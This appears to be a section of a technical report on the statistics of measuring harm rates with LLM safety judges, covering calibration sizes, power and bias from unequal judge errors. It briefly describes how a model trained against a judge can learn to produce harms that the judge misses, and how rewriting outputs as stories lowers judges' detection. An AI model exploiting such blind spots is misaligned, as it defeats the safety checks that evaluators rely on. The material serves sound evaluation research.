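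A test that a developer has already run without a margin can still be informative. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports, with each null result, the smallest effect that the data exclude and the smallest effect that the study had an 80% chance of detecting (2.8 standard errors). In one replication the estimated effect was close to zero, but the data could exclude only effects larger than 0.43 standard deviations, so the paper calls the result inconclusive. It also does not treat such bounds as proof of equivalence, because they were calculated from the data and not chosen in advance.

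Suppose the running judge flags 76 of 1,000 outputs from the old model and 78 of 1,000 from the new one. The difference is far from significant. After correction for the judge's errors, the estimated worsening is 0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −2.5 to 3.0. At the one-sided 5% level, the data rule out only a worsening of more than about 2.5 points. The test had an 80% chance of detecting a change only if it was at least about 3.9 points. If the old model's harm rate was 3%, the new one's could be 5%, so the developer could not justify a claim of no deterioration.

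## Deciding how many labelled examples are needed to calibrate the judge

The sample sizes so far don't account for uncertainty in the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which are estimated from only m1 harmful and m0 harmless calibration examples. This uncertainty hardly matters for some claims, but for others a calibration set of a few hundred examples leaves the test with little power, no matter how many outputs the judge labels.

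### When calibration error matters

If the judge has the same error rates on both models, its mistakes don't raise the false-alarm rate, so the developer can test for a change by comparing the flagged shares directly, without estimating Se or Sp. (Rough values still help in choosing n, and the developer needs labels to check that the errors really are equal, which the next section covers.)

Estimating the size of the change does require calibration. The corrected difference, D, is the apparent difference divided by the estimated J, and its variance is approximately

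variance of D = {[q1(1 − q1) + q2(1 − q2)] / n + D² × variance of J} / J²

where the variance of J is Se(1 − Se)/m1 + Sp(1 − Sp)/m0. An error in J stretches or shrinks the difference by some percentage, so its effect is proportional to D and disappears when D is zero. With 50 harmful and 200 harmless calibration examples, the standard error of J is about 0.045. In the running example, with 3,788 outputs per model, this raises the standard error of the corrected difference only from 0.71 to 0.72 points.

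If the developer estimates separate error rates for each model, the calibration errors no longer cancel. With 50 harmful and 200 harmless examples per model, the corrected difference has a standard error of 2.5 points even if the judge labels unlimited outputs, which is larger than the true difference of 2 points. To reach 80% power, the developer would need about 2,700 harmless examples per model, whereas labelling by hand would require only 1,139 outputs per model.

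Lee and colleagues found a similar problem when they ranked six chatbots by how often users preferred their answers. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the uncorrected win rates ranked all six correctly in 86% of random splits of the data. Correcting the win rates with a calibration set of 10% of the data lowered this to 46%. The corrections must have differed between models, because a single shared correction could not have changed the order. With 40% of the data used for calibration, correction raised the share of correct rankings from 61% to 75%. Correction also helped with weaker judges, whose uncorrected rankings were rarely right.

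An example in Hársfalvi's dissertation shows how an unnecessary correction can hide a clear result. In a trial of an antibiotic against leptospirosis, a bacterial infection, 3 of 509 treated patients and 25 of 513 on placebo tested positive. The difference is 4.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 6.3. After a correction that treats the test's estimated error rates as separate uncertainties in each group, the interval runs from −8.0 to 5.3. Both groups took the same test, so the raw comparison was already valid if the test's error rates were the same in both. The specificity estimate of 95.8%, from an outside study, also fits the trial badly, because it implies about 20 false positives among the treated patients, who had only 3 positive results.

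### The variance of one corrected rate

Estimating a single model's harm rate depends much more on calibration. The variance of the Rogan–Gladen correction, (q + Sp − 1)/J, depends on how much the result changes when each of its three estimates changes slightly. A small increase in the apparent rate q raises the corrected rate by 1/J times as much. A small increase in the estimated specificity raises the corrected rate by (1 − p)/J times as much, because specificity appears in both the numerator and J. Sensitivity appears only in J, so a small increase in its estimate lowers the corrected rate by p/J times as much.

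The three estimates come from separate samples, so their errors are independent. Squaring each multiplier, multiplying by that estimate's variance and adding the results gives

variance of the corrected rate = [q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m0 + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m1] / J²

Lee and colleagues derive the same expression with "correct" as the positive class. For a model with a 3% harm rate and the judge from the running example, the three parts are:

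| Source of uncertainty | Number | Standard error from this source alone | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs the judge labels | 1,691 | 0.76 points | 15% |
| Harmless calibration examples | 200 | 1.76 points | 84% |
| Harmful calibration examples | 50 | 0.15 points | 1% |
| All three | | 1.92 points | 100% |

The harmless examples matter most because the developer has to subtract a false-positive rate of about 5% from an apparent rate of 7.55%. The judge should flag about 10 of the 200 harmless examples, but anything from 4 to 16 would be unsurprising. The corrected harm rate is 6.3% if it flags 4 and slightly below zero if it flags 16.

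The next table compares different claims, assuming 50 harmful and 200 harmless calibration examples (per model in the last row) and unlimited outputs.

| What the developer wants to establish | Standard error from calibration alone |
|---|---|
| Whether the rate has changed, with equal errors | 0 |
| Whether the new model is worse by 1 point, with equal errors | 0.05 points |
| The size of a 2-point fall, with equal errors | 0.11 points |
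| One model's harm rate, when it is 3% | 1.8 points |
| The size of a 2-point fall, with separate error rates | 2.5 points |

A no-deterioration test with an absolute margin therefore needs only a rough estimate of J. A ratio margin needs much more calibration, because converting it requires an estimate of the old model's harm rate.

### The power ceiling

A test against a fixed limit needs the false-positive rate to convert the limit into an apparent one. Feng and colleagues account for the uncertainty by lowering the pass mark. The model passes if its flagged share is below

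L′ − 1.645 × √[L′(1 − L′)/n + L² × Se(1 − Se)/m1 + (1 − L)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m0]

where L′ is the apparent limit and the developer uses estimates of L′, Se and Sp. Suppose the limit is 5%, the true rate is 3%, and the estimates happen to be exactly right. With known error rates, the model could have up to 136 flags among 1,691 outputs. With 200 harmless and 50 harmful calibration examples, it can have only 110, although about 128 are expected. Its chance of passing falls from 80% to 27%.

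Adding outputs shrinks only the first term under the square root. The other two depend on the calibration set. The square root of their sum, which is the standard error that would remain with unlimited outputs, is 0.0148 here. The expected flagged share is 0.017 below the apparent limit, or 1.15 of these standard errors, and the test requires 1.645. The highest power this calibration set allows is therefore about 31%, the chance that random error makes up the remaining 0.50.

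With unlimited outputs, the only remaining random error comes from the calibration set. The safe model passes if the judge flags about 12 or more of the 200 harmless examples, when the expected number is 10, because the developer then overestimates the false-positive rate and sets a more generous pass mark.

To reach 80% power, the gap of 0.017 has to equal 1.645 + 0.84 standard errors. Keeping the 50 harmful examples and solving for m0 gives

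m0 = (1 − L)² × Sp(1 − Sp) / {[J(L − p) / (1.645 + 0.84)]² − L² × Se(1 − Se)/m1}

which is about 1,015 harmless examples, even with unlimited outputs. The table shows the power for other combinations.

| Harmless calibration examples (with 50 harmful) | Power with 1,691 outputs | With 10,000 outputs | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19% | 20% | 20% |
| 200 | 27% | 30% | 31% |
| 500 | 42% | 53% | 56% |
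| 1,000 | 53% | 74% | 80% |
| 2,000 | 63% | 90% | 95% |
| Error rates known exactly | 80% | nearly 100% | 100% |

Planning for the bare minimum of 1,015 harmless examples is wasteful, because the number of outputs the judge must label rises steeply near it. With 2,000 harmless examples, about 3,800 outputs give 80% power, while with 1,250 the test needs about 10,000. A developer can therefore use more judge labels to make up for fewer human labels, but only above the minimum.

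Feng and colleagues call the difference between the last row and the others the "Oracle Gap". The oracle is an imaginary evaluator who knows the judge's error rates. They prove that when the judge labels many outputs, a test that uses estimated rates always has less power than the oracle's test.

They also state that the false-pass rate stays near 5% for the calibration set the developer has. This can be true only on average over calibration sets, and their proof does average over the error-rate estimates. With unlimited outputs and a given calibration set, a model exactly at the limit either always passes or always fails, so retesting on new outputs with the same set gives no protection against an unlucky set. The 5% also relies on a normal approximation, which is conservative in this example. An exact calculation gives an average false-pass rate of about 2% when outputs are unlimited.

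### When labelling outputs by hand is better

Calibrating the judge takes 1,065 human labels, 1,015 on harmless examples and 50 on harmful ones. The same test needs only 631 perfect labels on a random sample of the model's own outputs. For this judge and a single model, calibration therefore takes more human labelling than it saves.

Lee and colleagues work out when the calibrated judge gives the more precise estimate, assuming that it labels unlimited outputs and that the calibration set is a large random sample. With m human labels, the variance is p(1 − p)/m if the developer estimates the harm rate from those labels directly. If the developer uses them to calibrate the judge instead, it is

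[(1 − p) × Sp(1 − Sp) + p × Se(1 − Se)] / (J² × m)

The bracketed term is the part of the variance of the judge's labels that comes from its errors. The calibrated judge is therefore better when errors account for less than half of that variance, or equivalently when ρ² is above 0.5. In the running example, ρ² is 0.30 at a 3% harm rate. The judge would have an advantage only if the harm rate were between about 8% and 87%, or if its specificity were about 98%.

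Judges often fall short of this threshold. When Lee and colleagues compared seven language-model judges with users' preferences about one chatbot's answers, none met it, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons. In both cases the models judged which answer was better, and win rates were far above typical harm rates, so these results don't show how the same models would do as safety judges.

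Feng and colleagues derive a similar condition for the test against a limit, and the two conditions match when the true rate is close to the limit. Their simulations used a limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. At a rate that high, even the judge from the running example would often beat human labels alone. They also tested small language models that classify toxic comments and hate speech, and an older chatbot, Alpaca-7B, that sometimes gives unsafe answers. The calibrated test had clearly more power than human labels alone when the judge was accurate, but less power when the judge was inaccurate. Prediction-powered inference, which a later section explains, usually did better than the calibrated test, especially with poor judges.

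Calibration is more attractive when the developer can use one calibration set for many models. With 1,250 harmless and 50 harmful examples, and 10,000 judge-labelled outputs per model, the developer could test ten models against the 5% limit. Ten such tests would take 6,310 labels if done by hand. The models can have different harm rates, because the correction relies only on the judge's error rates among harmful and among harmless outputs, but those error rates have to be the same for all ten models. The ten results also share the calibration set's sampling error, so if the set makes the false-positive rate look too low, all ten models become harder to pass.

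### Dividing the labels between harmful and harmless examples

A developer with a fixed labelling budget can choose how many examples of each kind to collect. The calibration part of the variance is smallest when

m0 / m1 = (1 − p) × √[Sp(1 − Sp)] / {p × √[Se(1 − Se)]}

For the judge in the running example and a 3% harm rate, the ratio is about 23 harmless examples for each harmful one. For a test against a 5% limit, L replaces p, which lowers the ratio to about 14 to 1.

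The developer doesn't know Se and Sp before collecting the labels, so Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot of about 10 harmful and 10 harmless examples. They add one imaginary correct label and one imaginary wrong label to each group, so that neither estimated error rate can be zero. In a safety evaluator's notation, the remaining labels then bring the ratio to approximately

m0 / m1 = (1/q − 1) × √[(1 − Sp)/(1 − Se)]

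where q is the share of outputs the judge flags. If the judge catches 9 of the 10 harmful examples and passes all 10 harmless ones, the estimated error rates after this adjustment are 16.7% and 8.3%. With a flagged share of 7.55%, the ratio is 8.7 to 1.

This is well below the best ratio of 23 to 1, because the rule assumes that the judge is nearly perfect and that the flagged share is close to the true rate. When harm is rare, most flags can be false. Replacing q with the corrected rate of 3% gives 22.9 to 1. The next table compares ways of dividing 1,000 calibration labels, again with unlimited outputs.

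| Division | Harmless | Harmful | Standard error of the corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 500 | 500 | 1.11 points |
| Lee's rule with the flagged share | 896 | 104 | 0.84 points |
| Random sample at 3% harm | 970 | 30 | 0.82 points |
| Best division | 959 | 41 | 0.82 points |

A random sample does almost as well as the best split between harmful and harmless examples, so a developer who only wants to estimate a low harm rate doesn't need to search for extra harmful ones. The approximate rule loses little precision, but finding 104 harmful outputs at a 3% rate would mean labelling about 3,500 random outputs. Extra harmful examples are more useful for checking whether the judge misses particular kinds of harm.

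To estimate a 3% harm rate to within 1 percentage point with 95% confidence, the developer would need about 2,600 calibration labels under the best division. Labelling a random sample by hand would take about 1,100 labels.

Lee and colleagues also give a planning example for a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity that flags 30% of outputs. They write that about 200 calibration examples, divided equally, give an interval narrower than 10 points. But their formula gives a width of about 13 points for 200 examples, and requires about 360 examples for a width of 10. The flagged share in this example equals the judge's false-positive rate, so the estimated true rate is zero. The formula then cuts off the negative half of the interval, so even these widths understate the uncertainty.

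In simulations with 1,000 outputs and 200 calibration examples, about 95% of the corrected intervals contained the true rate. For most of the true rates simulated, intervals based on the uncorrected share almost never did. When users' votes on chatbots served as the true labels and 10% of the data was used for calibration, between 95% and 99% of the corrected intervals contained the true value, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

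### Sample sizes when specificity comes from a small study

Hársfalvi calculated how many observations a test needs when its specificity comes from a validation study, which is the medical equivalent of a calibration set. The test has 100% sensitivity and must distinguish a true rate of 10% from a reference rate of 1%.

| Harmless validation examples | Sp 100% | Sp 99% | Sp 98% | Sp 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
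| 25 | over 10,000 | over 10,000 | over 10,000 | over 10,000 |
| 50 | 125 | 468 | over 10,000 | over 10,000 |
| 100 | 55 | 84 | 122 | 674 |
| 500 | 43 | 52 | 64 | 105 |
| 1,000 | 43 | 51 | 69 | 95 |
| Specificity known exactly | 43 | 51 | 67 | 94 |

With 95% specificity and 100 validation examples, the test needs 674 observations instead of 94, about seven times as many. Hársfalvi describes 674 as nearly 16 times the figure for known specificity, but that ratio matches the 43 observations needed with a perfect test. The 16-fold increase therefore combines the cost of the false positives with the cost of not knowing exactly how common they are. (A few entries, such as 64 and 67, are out of order, probably because the calculation used simulated power.)

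The first row shows that 25 harmless examples may be too few, even if the judge labels all of them correctly. The judge's false-positive rate could still be as high as 13% (the upper end of a 95% interval), so false positives alone could explain a flagged share of 10%. Many of the entries over 10,000 probably reflect a power ceiling, in which case no number of observations would be enough.

The same is true of the tuberculosis survey from the previous section, which needed 2,536 farms if the rapid test's error rates were known. When Hársfalvi allowed for the uncertainty in error rates estimated from the manufacturer's validation study, which used 323 samples for specificity and 153 for sensitivity, the requirement rose to more than 50,000 farms. The ceiling formula gives a maximum power of about 20% for a two-sided 5% test, however many farms were surveyed. The inspector would need a larger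 validation study or a more specific test.

### When no sample gives the desired precision

Rahme and colleagues reached the same conclusion using Bayesian methods. They use probability distributions to represent what is known about the harm rate, sensitivity and specificity, and choose a sample large enough for an interval of fixed width to contain the true rate with 95% probability on average.

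Suppose a condition affects fewer than 10% of people, and a test for it has sensitivity and specificity of exactly 90%. Estimating the condition's rate with a 95% interval 4 percentage points wide then takes 1,473 people. If both values are instead known only to lie between 90% and 100%, the same sample size gives an interval with just a 62% probability of containing the true rate, even though the test is better on average. When only the sensitivity is uncertain, by 5 points in either direction, that probability is 94.7%. A judge with a well-measured false-positive rate can therefore be more useful than a more accurate judge whose false-positive rate is uncertain.

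In their parasite survey, 2,000 women were too few under the more cautious reading of the evidence about the test. The researchers fitted a curve to their simulations and estimated that 56,506 would be enough. The true number may be higher, because the curve predicted 93.0% coverage for 5,000 women, while a direct simulation gave 92.1%, hardly more than for 3,000. Doubling the validation data by testing 90 more women whose infection status is known would reduce the requirement to 605 women of unknown status, if the proportion of correct results stayed the same.

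### Using bounds on the judge's error rates

A developer with few human labels may still be able to rule out some error rates as implausible. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, use such bounds to make the estimate of the harm rate more stable. They choose the harm rate, sensitivity and false-positive rate that make the observed human and judge labels most probable, but restrict the judge's error rates to 75% intervals calculated from the human labels, which narrow as more human labels are collected.

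Narrow ranges for the judge's error rates reduce the variance but introduce bias if the true rates lie outside them. Shen and colleagues show this trade-off by analysing the extreme case in which the developer fixes each error rate at a single value. When harm is rare, a one-point error in the assumed false-positive rate causes far more bias than a one-point error in the assumed sensitivity, about 32 times as much at a 3% harm rate.

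Suppose the developer has 200 randomly chosen outputs labelled by humans and 10,000 labelled only by the judge from the running example. Their formulas give the estimated harm rate a standard error of about 1.0 point if the error rates are estimated freely, and 0.3 points if both are fixed at their true values. But if the developer fixes the specificity at 96% when it is really 95%, the estimate is about 1.1 points too high on average, which more than cancels the gain. More data reduces the variance but not this bias, so fixing the error rates is most useful when labels are scarce and becomes counterproductive as labels accumulate.

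In experiments on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the version with ranges reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the leading alternatives, which is roughly equivalent to having 10% more human labels. Grouping the outputs by the judge's confidence and estimating the error rates separately in each group reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30%. The method uses the same human labels to set the ranges and to compute the main estimate, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover this reuse.

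These results measure how accurate an estimate is, not how often a test based on it would pass an unsafe model. A developer with a fixed limit on the harm rate would have to check that separately, because even a small downward bias in the estimate makes an unsafe model more likely to pass.

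## Checking whether the judge errs equally on both models

The figure of 3,788 outputs per model in the running example assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both models. If either differs, a larger sample can make the test more likely to report a change that never happened.

### How unequal errors create a false difference

The judge flags a share Se of a model's harmful outputs and a share 1 − Sp of its harmless ones. If both models have the same true harm rate p, subtracting the old model's flagged share from the new one's gives

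q2 − q1 = (1 − p) × (difference in false-positive rates) + p × (difference in sensitivities)

where both differences are new minus old. Suppose 3% of each model's outputs are harmful and the judge catches 90% of them, but it wrongly flags 5% of the old model's harmless outputs and 6% of the new model's. The expected flagged shares are 7.55% and 8.52%, a false difference of 0.97 points. If the developer corrects both with the old model's error rates, the new model's harm rate appears to be 4.1% instead of 3%.

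| Outputs per model | Standard error of the difference | Chance that a 5% test reports a change |
|---|---|---|
| 1,139 | 1.14 points | 14% |
| 3,788 | 0.62 points | 34% |
| 10,000 | 0.38 points | 71% |
| 20,000 | 0.27 points | 95% |

As the sample grows, the standard error shrinks but the false difference stays at 0.97 points, so more data makes the wrong conclusion seem more certain. Epidemiologists call this a systematic error. EFSA's *Draft for internal testing Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence* notes that such an error would be present even in an infinitely large study.

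Unequal errors can also hide a real improvement. If the harm rate falls from 4% to 2% while the judge's false-positive rate rises from 5% to 6%, the flagged share falls by only 0.7 points, and a test with 3,788 outputs per model has about 21% power. If the false-positive rate rises to 7%, the judge flags a larger share of the safer model's outputs.

A test for no deterioration is just as vulnerable. With the 1-point margin and 11,946 outputs per model from the earlier example, a new model that is 1 point worse than the old one should pass only 5% of the time. But if the judge's false-positive rate is 4% on the new model and 5% on the old one, the new model passes about 88% of the time.

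At a 3% harm rate, a gap between the two models in the judge's false-positive rate again biases the comparison about 32 times as much as an equal gap in sensitivity. Goldberg (1975), in *The Effects of Misclassification on the Bias in the Difference*, examined realistic levels of error in medical screening and found that false-positive rates, especially the difference between them, caused most of the bias in comparisons of two proportions.

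### Why a new model can change the judge's errors

A judge's error rates depend on the outputs it reads, and a new model may write differently from the old one. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested how much style alone affects those rates. The researchers took 100 model outputs with human labels, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. People who labelled the rewritten outputs agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting hardly changed which outputs were harmful.

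Four safety judges then labelled every version. Lists made little difference, but stories raised one judge's false-negative rate by 0.24. The table shows the results for stories. Its last column gives the calculated change in the share of outputs each judge would flag if a model with a 3% harm rate switched from the original style to stories.

| Judge | Harms missed, original → story | Harmless outputs flagged, original → story | Change in flagged share at 3% harm |
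|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% → 36% | 22% → 14% | −8.5 points |
| ShieldGemma | 50% → 70% | 10% → 4% | −6.4 points |
| LLaMA Guard | 4% → 2% | 12% → 18% | +5.9 points |
| WildGuard | 2% → 12% | 12% → 6% | −6.1 points |

Nearly all of the change in the last column comes from false positives, although the paper emphasises the missed harms. The evidence for the false-positive changes is weaker, because each rate is based on 50 outputs, so a change of 6 points is a net change of three outputs. Two real models would also rarely differ in style as much as a chat answer and a story do. But even a tenth of these changes would matter in a test for a true difference of 2 points.

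An output's length and the way a model refuses can have similar effects. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) collects cases from earlier safety tests. In one, two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for harm, but rarely made this mistake with other models. In another, measured harm fell as outputs grew longer, and Chouldechova and colleagues think the judge's error rates may have varied with length. Another judge flagged responses that contained only a special marker, until the researchers filtered them out.

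Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI safety, gives the example of one model that refuses at length and another that refuses briefly. A long or partial refusal may discuss the harmful subject before declining, which gives the judge more text to misread. If the judge wrongly flags such refusals more often than brief ones, the model that writes them will look less safe than an equally safe model that refuses briefly.

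Training can also make the judge's errors differ between the models if the developer uses the same judge to train the new model and to test it. The new model may learn to avoid the harmful outputs that the judge recognises while still producing those it misses. Suppose the true harm rate stays at 4%, but the judge's sensitivity falls from 90% on the old model to 50% on the new one. The flagged share falls from 8.4% to 6.8%, almost exactly as it would if the harm rate had halved with sensitivity unchanged. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, describe a related failure. Judges often reward longer answers whatever their quality, so a developer who picks the version of a system with the best score may pick one that users dislike. Using a separate judge for the final test reduces the problem, provided that it does not miss the same harmful outputs as the first.

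### When the topics or the judge change

Error rates also vary by topic. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) ran Garak, an open-source tool for testing language models, on three models and collected about 23,000 outputs across 25 test categories. They used GPT-5.2 for reference labels in 22 of the categories. Another model, Grok-4.1, agreed with all of those labels in two categories but with only 59.5% in a third.

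If the judge's error rates vary by topic, giving the two models different mixes of prompts can create a false difference between them. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless outputs on easy topics and 8% on hard ones has a false-positive rate of 5% when the topics are evenly divided, and 6% when two-thirds are hard. When harms are rare, giving both models the same mix of prompts largely removes this problem, because almost all outputs are harmless and the harmless outputs therefore cover nearly the same mix of topics for both models. The judge's sensitivity can still differ between the models, since the new model's remaining harmful outputs may be concentrated in topics where the judge misses more of them.

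A developer who labels the two models with different judges creates unequal errors. Erez and colleagues compared Garak's evaluators, most of which look for keywords or other fixed patterns, with Grok-4.1 on the same outputs. The two disagreed on more than 5% of outputs in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of outputs in six of them. Across those 22 categories, Garak's evaluators agreed with the reference labels 72% of the time, and Grok-4.1 agreed 89% of the time.

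The paper also reports that measured rates can vary by up to ±33% depending on the evaluator. It calculates that range from the share of outputs on which Grok-4.1 and GPT-5.2 disagree, so the measured rate would move that far only if every disagreement went the same way, and usually some cancel out. When one of the researchers labelled 200 outputs, GPT-5.2 disagreed with the researcher on 14, 10 in one direction and 4 in the other, so their measured rates differed by 3 points.

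The same problem arises when a developer compares a new model's flagged share with a figure published for the old model a year earlier. The judge may have changed since then, or someone may have reworded its instructions. In tests of four judges, *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that rewording the written policy without changing its meaning flipped an estimated 2.7% to 21.5% of verdicts on unambiguous cases, depending on the judge. The developer should keep the old model's outputs and label them again with the same judge and instructions used for the new model's outputs.

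### Shared and separate calibration

The same judge can have different error rates on two models, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* found with HarmBench's classifier. Fiedler examined shared calibration, in which a developer measures the judge's error rates on one model and uses them to correct another model's results.

Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the multiple-choice exam questions mentioned earlier. Two larger models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, judged the answers. The judges read each answer's reasoning with the final choice removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The answer key supplied the true labels, so Fiedler could compare each estimate with the real difference in accuracy.

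A third of the questions formed the calibration set. The shared correction used the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers only, as if Qwen were an existing model with human labels and Gemma a new one without them. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Subject and judge | True difference | Uncorrected | Shared calibration | Separate calibration |
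|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 (−7.0 to −0.7) | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −0.8 (−8.6 to 7.2) |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |

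In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model, but the uncorrected and shared estimates both put Qwen ahead, with intervals far from zero. The shared correction made the error worse because it only divides the uncorrected difference by J. Dividing by J cannot change the sign of a false difference, and it enlarges that difference more when J is lower.

Separate calibration avoided the confident mistakes, but its intervals in biology were too wide to be useful because the judges' J on Gemma 3's answers was below 0.2. Prediction-powered inference, explained in the next section, gave narrower intervals and the right direction in biology, though it overestimated the difference.

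Fiedler recommends checking the confidence interval for the difference between the judge's J on the two models' answers before using a shared calibration for both. In biology, J was 0.29 lower on Gemma 3's answers than on Qwen's with one judge and 0.35 lower with the other. Neither interval included zero, a clear warning against sharing the calibration.

In mathematics, the models were almost tied, and the intervals for the difference in J did include zero (−0.25 to 0.02 and −0.14 to 0.08). Yet the uncorrected and shared estimates still showed Qwen significantly ahead with both judges. When two models are nearly equal, a modest difference in judge errors can outweigh the true difference. Fiedler therefore treats an interval that includes zero as necessary but not sufficient for shared calibration.

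### Why equal J does not mean equal errors

The difference in J can miss the error that matters most for rare harms. The flagged share is the false-positive rate plus J × p, so for two models with the same true rate, the false difference can also be written as

q2 − q1 = (difference in false-positive rates) + p × (difference in J)

If J is the same on both models, the second term disappears and the full difference in false-positive rates remains. Suppose the judge has 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate on the old model, and 91% and 6% on the new one. J is 0.85 on both, but the flagged shares differ by one point. Fiedler's formula for the bias from shared calibration, rewritten with harmful outputs as the positive class, gives that difference divided by J, or about 1.2 points.

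Equal accuracy also doesn't show that the judge errs equally on both models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half of the outputs from each of two systems are truly harmful and the judge is right on 80% of both sets, yet it is expected to flag 46% of one system's outputs and 60% of the other's. Its sensitivity and false-positive rate are therefore 76% and 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second, so J is 0.60 on both. If only 3% of each system's outputs were harmful, the judge would flag about 18% of the first system's outputs and 32% of the second's.

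The same thing happened in Fiedler's engineering questions with Mistral Large as the judge. It accepted 36% of Gemma 3's wrong answers but only 20% of Qwen's, and the interval for the difference excluded zero. It also accepted slightly more of Gemma's correct answers, which made the difference in J smaller, and the interval for that difference ran from −0.25 to 0.04. The uncorrected comparison put Gemma 9.3 points ahead, but its true lead was 1.2 points. Fiedler's simulations could not reveal this weakness because they set sensitivity equal to specificity for each model, so the false-positive rates could differ only if J did too.

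J is also hard to estimate when harmful examples are scarce. With 50 harmful and 200 harmless calibration examples per model, the 95% interval for the difference in J extends about 12.5 points either side of the estimate, and the harmful examples account for almost 90% of the estimate's variance. That interval is too wide to reveal much about a 1-point difference in false-positive rates. A developer should compare the two false-positive rates and the two sensitivities separately, and weight each difference by the share of outputs it affects.

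Landesberg and Narayan propose a different audit. They use reference labels from one system to learn how to predict the true score from the judge's score, then check on a small labelled sample from every other system whether the predictions are right on average. In a test on 4,961 chatbot prompts, predictions learned from a base system passed this check for three variants but failed it for a deliberately unhelpful one, where they were off by 0.31. The reference labels came from GPT-5, so the test did not compare the judge with people. An unhelpful system is also an easy case to catch.

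The audit has a more basic problem when the judge only labels outputs harmful or harmless. The judge's precision depends on the harm rate, so it can differ between two models even if the judge errs equally on both. In the running example, predictions learned from the old model would put the new model's harm rate at 3.3% when it is really 2%, and the new model would fail the audit because it is safer.

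### Planning with a bound on the difference

Since no finite calibration set can show that the error rates are exactly equal, the developer has to decide how large a difference the test should withstand. The plan starts with a random sample of outputs from each model, which people label without knowing which model wrote them. From these labels the developer estimates the judge's false-positive rate and sensitivity on each model, and sets a bound on how much each could differ. The largest false difference that the bounds allow is

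b = (1 − p) × (bound on the false-positive difference) + p × (bound on the sensitivity difference)

where p is the midpoint of the two true rates. For bounds of 0.5 points on the false-positive rate and 5 points on sensitivity, b is 0.485 + 0.15, or about 0.64 points.

If the true harm rates are equal, the judge alone could make the flagged shares differ by b. To keep the false-alarm rate within 5%, the developer should report a change only if the measured difference exceeds b by at least 1.96 standard errors. This leaves less of the true change to detect, so the sample size becomes

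n = (z for significance + z for power)² × [q1(1 − q1) + q2(1 − q2)] / (J × |p1 − p2| − b)²

A fall from 4% to 2% appears as a drop of 1.7 points, and subtracting b leaves about 1.07 points. The developer then needs about 9,650 outputs per model instead of 3,788.

That sample gives 80% power if the judge errs equally on both models. In the worst case, the judge's errors offset part of the real change, and the expected difference is only 1.07 points before the test subtracts b. The developer has to subtract 2b in the formula to guarantee 80% power in that case. The table keeps the 5-point bound on sensitivity.

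| Bound on the false-positive difference | b | n per model, subtracting b | n per model, subtracting 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 points | 0.39 points | 6,400 | 13,100 |
| 0.5 points | 0.64 points | 9,650 | 59,200 |
| 1 point | 1.12 points | 32,500 | No sample is enough |
| 1.6 points | 1.70 points | No sample is enough | No sample is enough |

Obtaining a tight bound takes a great many human labels. Suppose the judge's false-positive rate really is 5% on both models, and the developer wants an 80% chance that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within 1 point of zero. The number of harmless calibration examples needed per model is

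m0 = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2 × Sp(1 − Sp) / 0.01²

which is about 8,100. The second z-value is 1.282 instead of 0.84 because the interval can miss on either side. Excluding a difference of half a point takes four times as many examples, about 32,500 per model.

A small check can therefore be falsely reassuring. With 200 harmless examples per model, a test has about a 7% chance of detecting a difference between false-positive rates of 5% and 6%. The 95% interval for the difference would typically extend 4.3 percentage points on either side of the estimate, which is too loose a bound to allow any useful test.

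These numbers make it impractical to show that the running example's judge has nearly equal error rates on the two models. Calibrating the judge separately on each model or labelling the outputs by hand takes fewer human labels. A more specific judge reduces the number of examples needed. If its false-positive rate is 1% on both models, ruling out a difference of 1 percentage point takes about 1,700 examples per model.

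Having accurate reviewers check every flag, as described earlier, is usually a better remedy, because then only a difference in sensitivity can bias the comparison. If that difference is at most 5 points, b is 0.15 points. The test then needs about 1,510 outputs per model with b subtracted, or 1,830 with 2b subtracted, and the reviewers read fewer than 300 flagged outputs in total.

Evaluators will often have to set the bound on sensitivity by judgement. Ruling out a 5-point difference would take about 620 harmful examples per model, which at a 2% harm rate means labelling about 31,000 outputs per model. Ruling out a 20-point difference takes about 39 harmful examples per model. With that looser bound, and with humans checking the flagged outputs, the test needs about 2,900 outputs per model if it subtracts b and 11,400 if it subtracts 2b.

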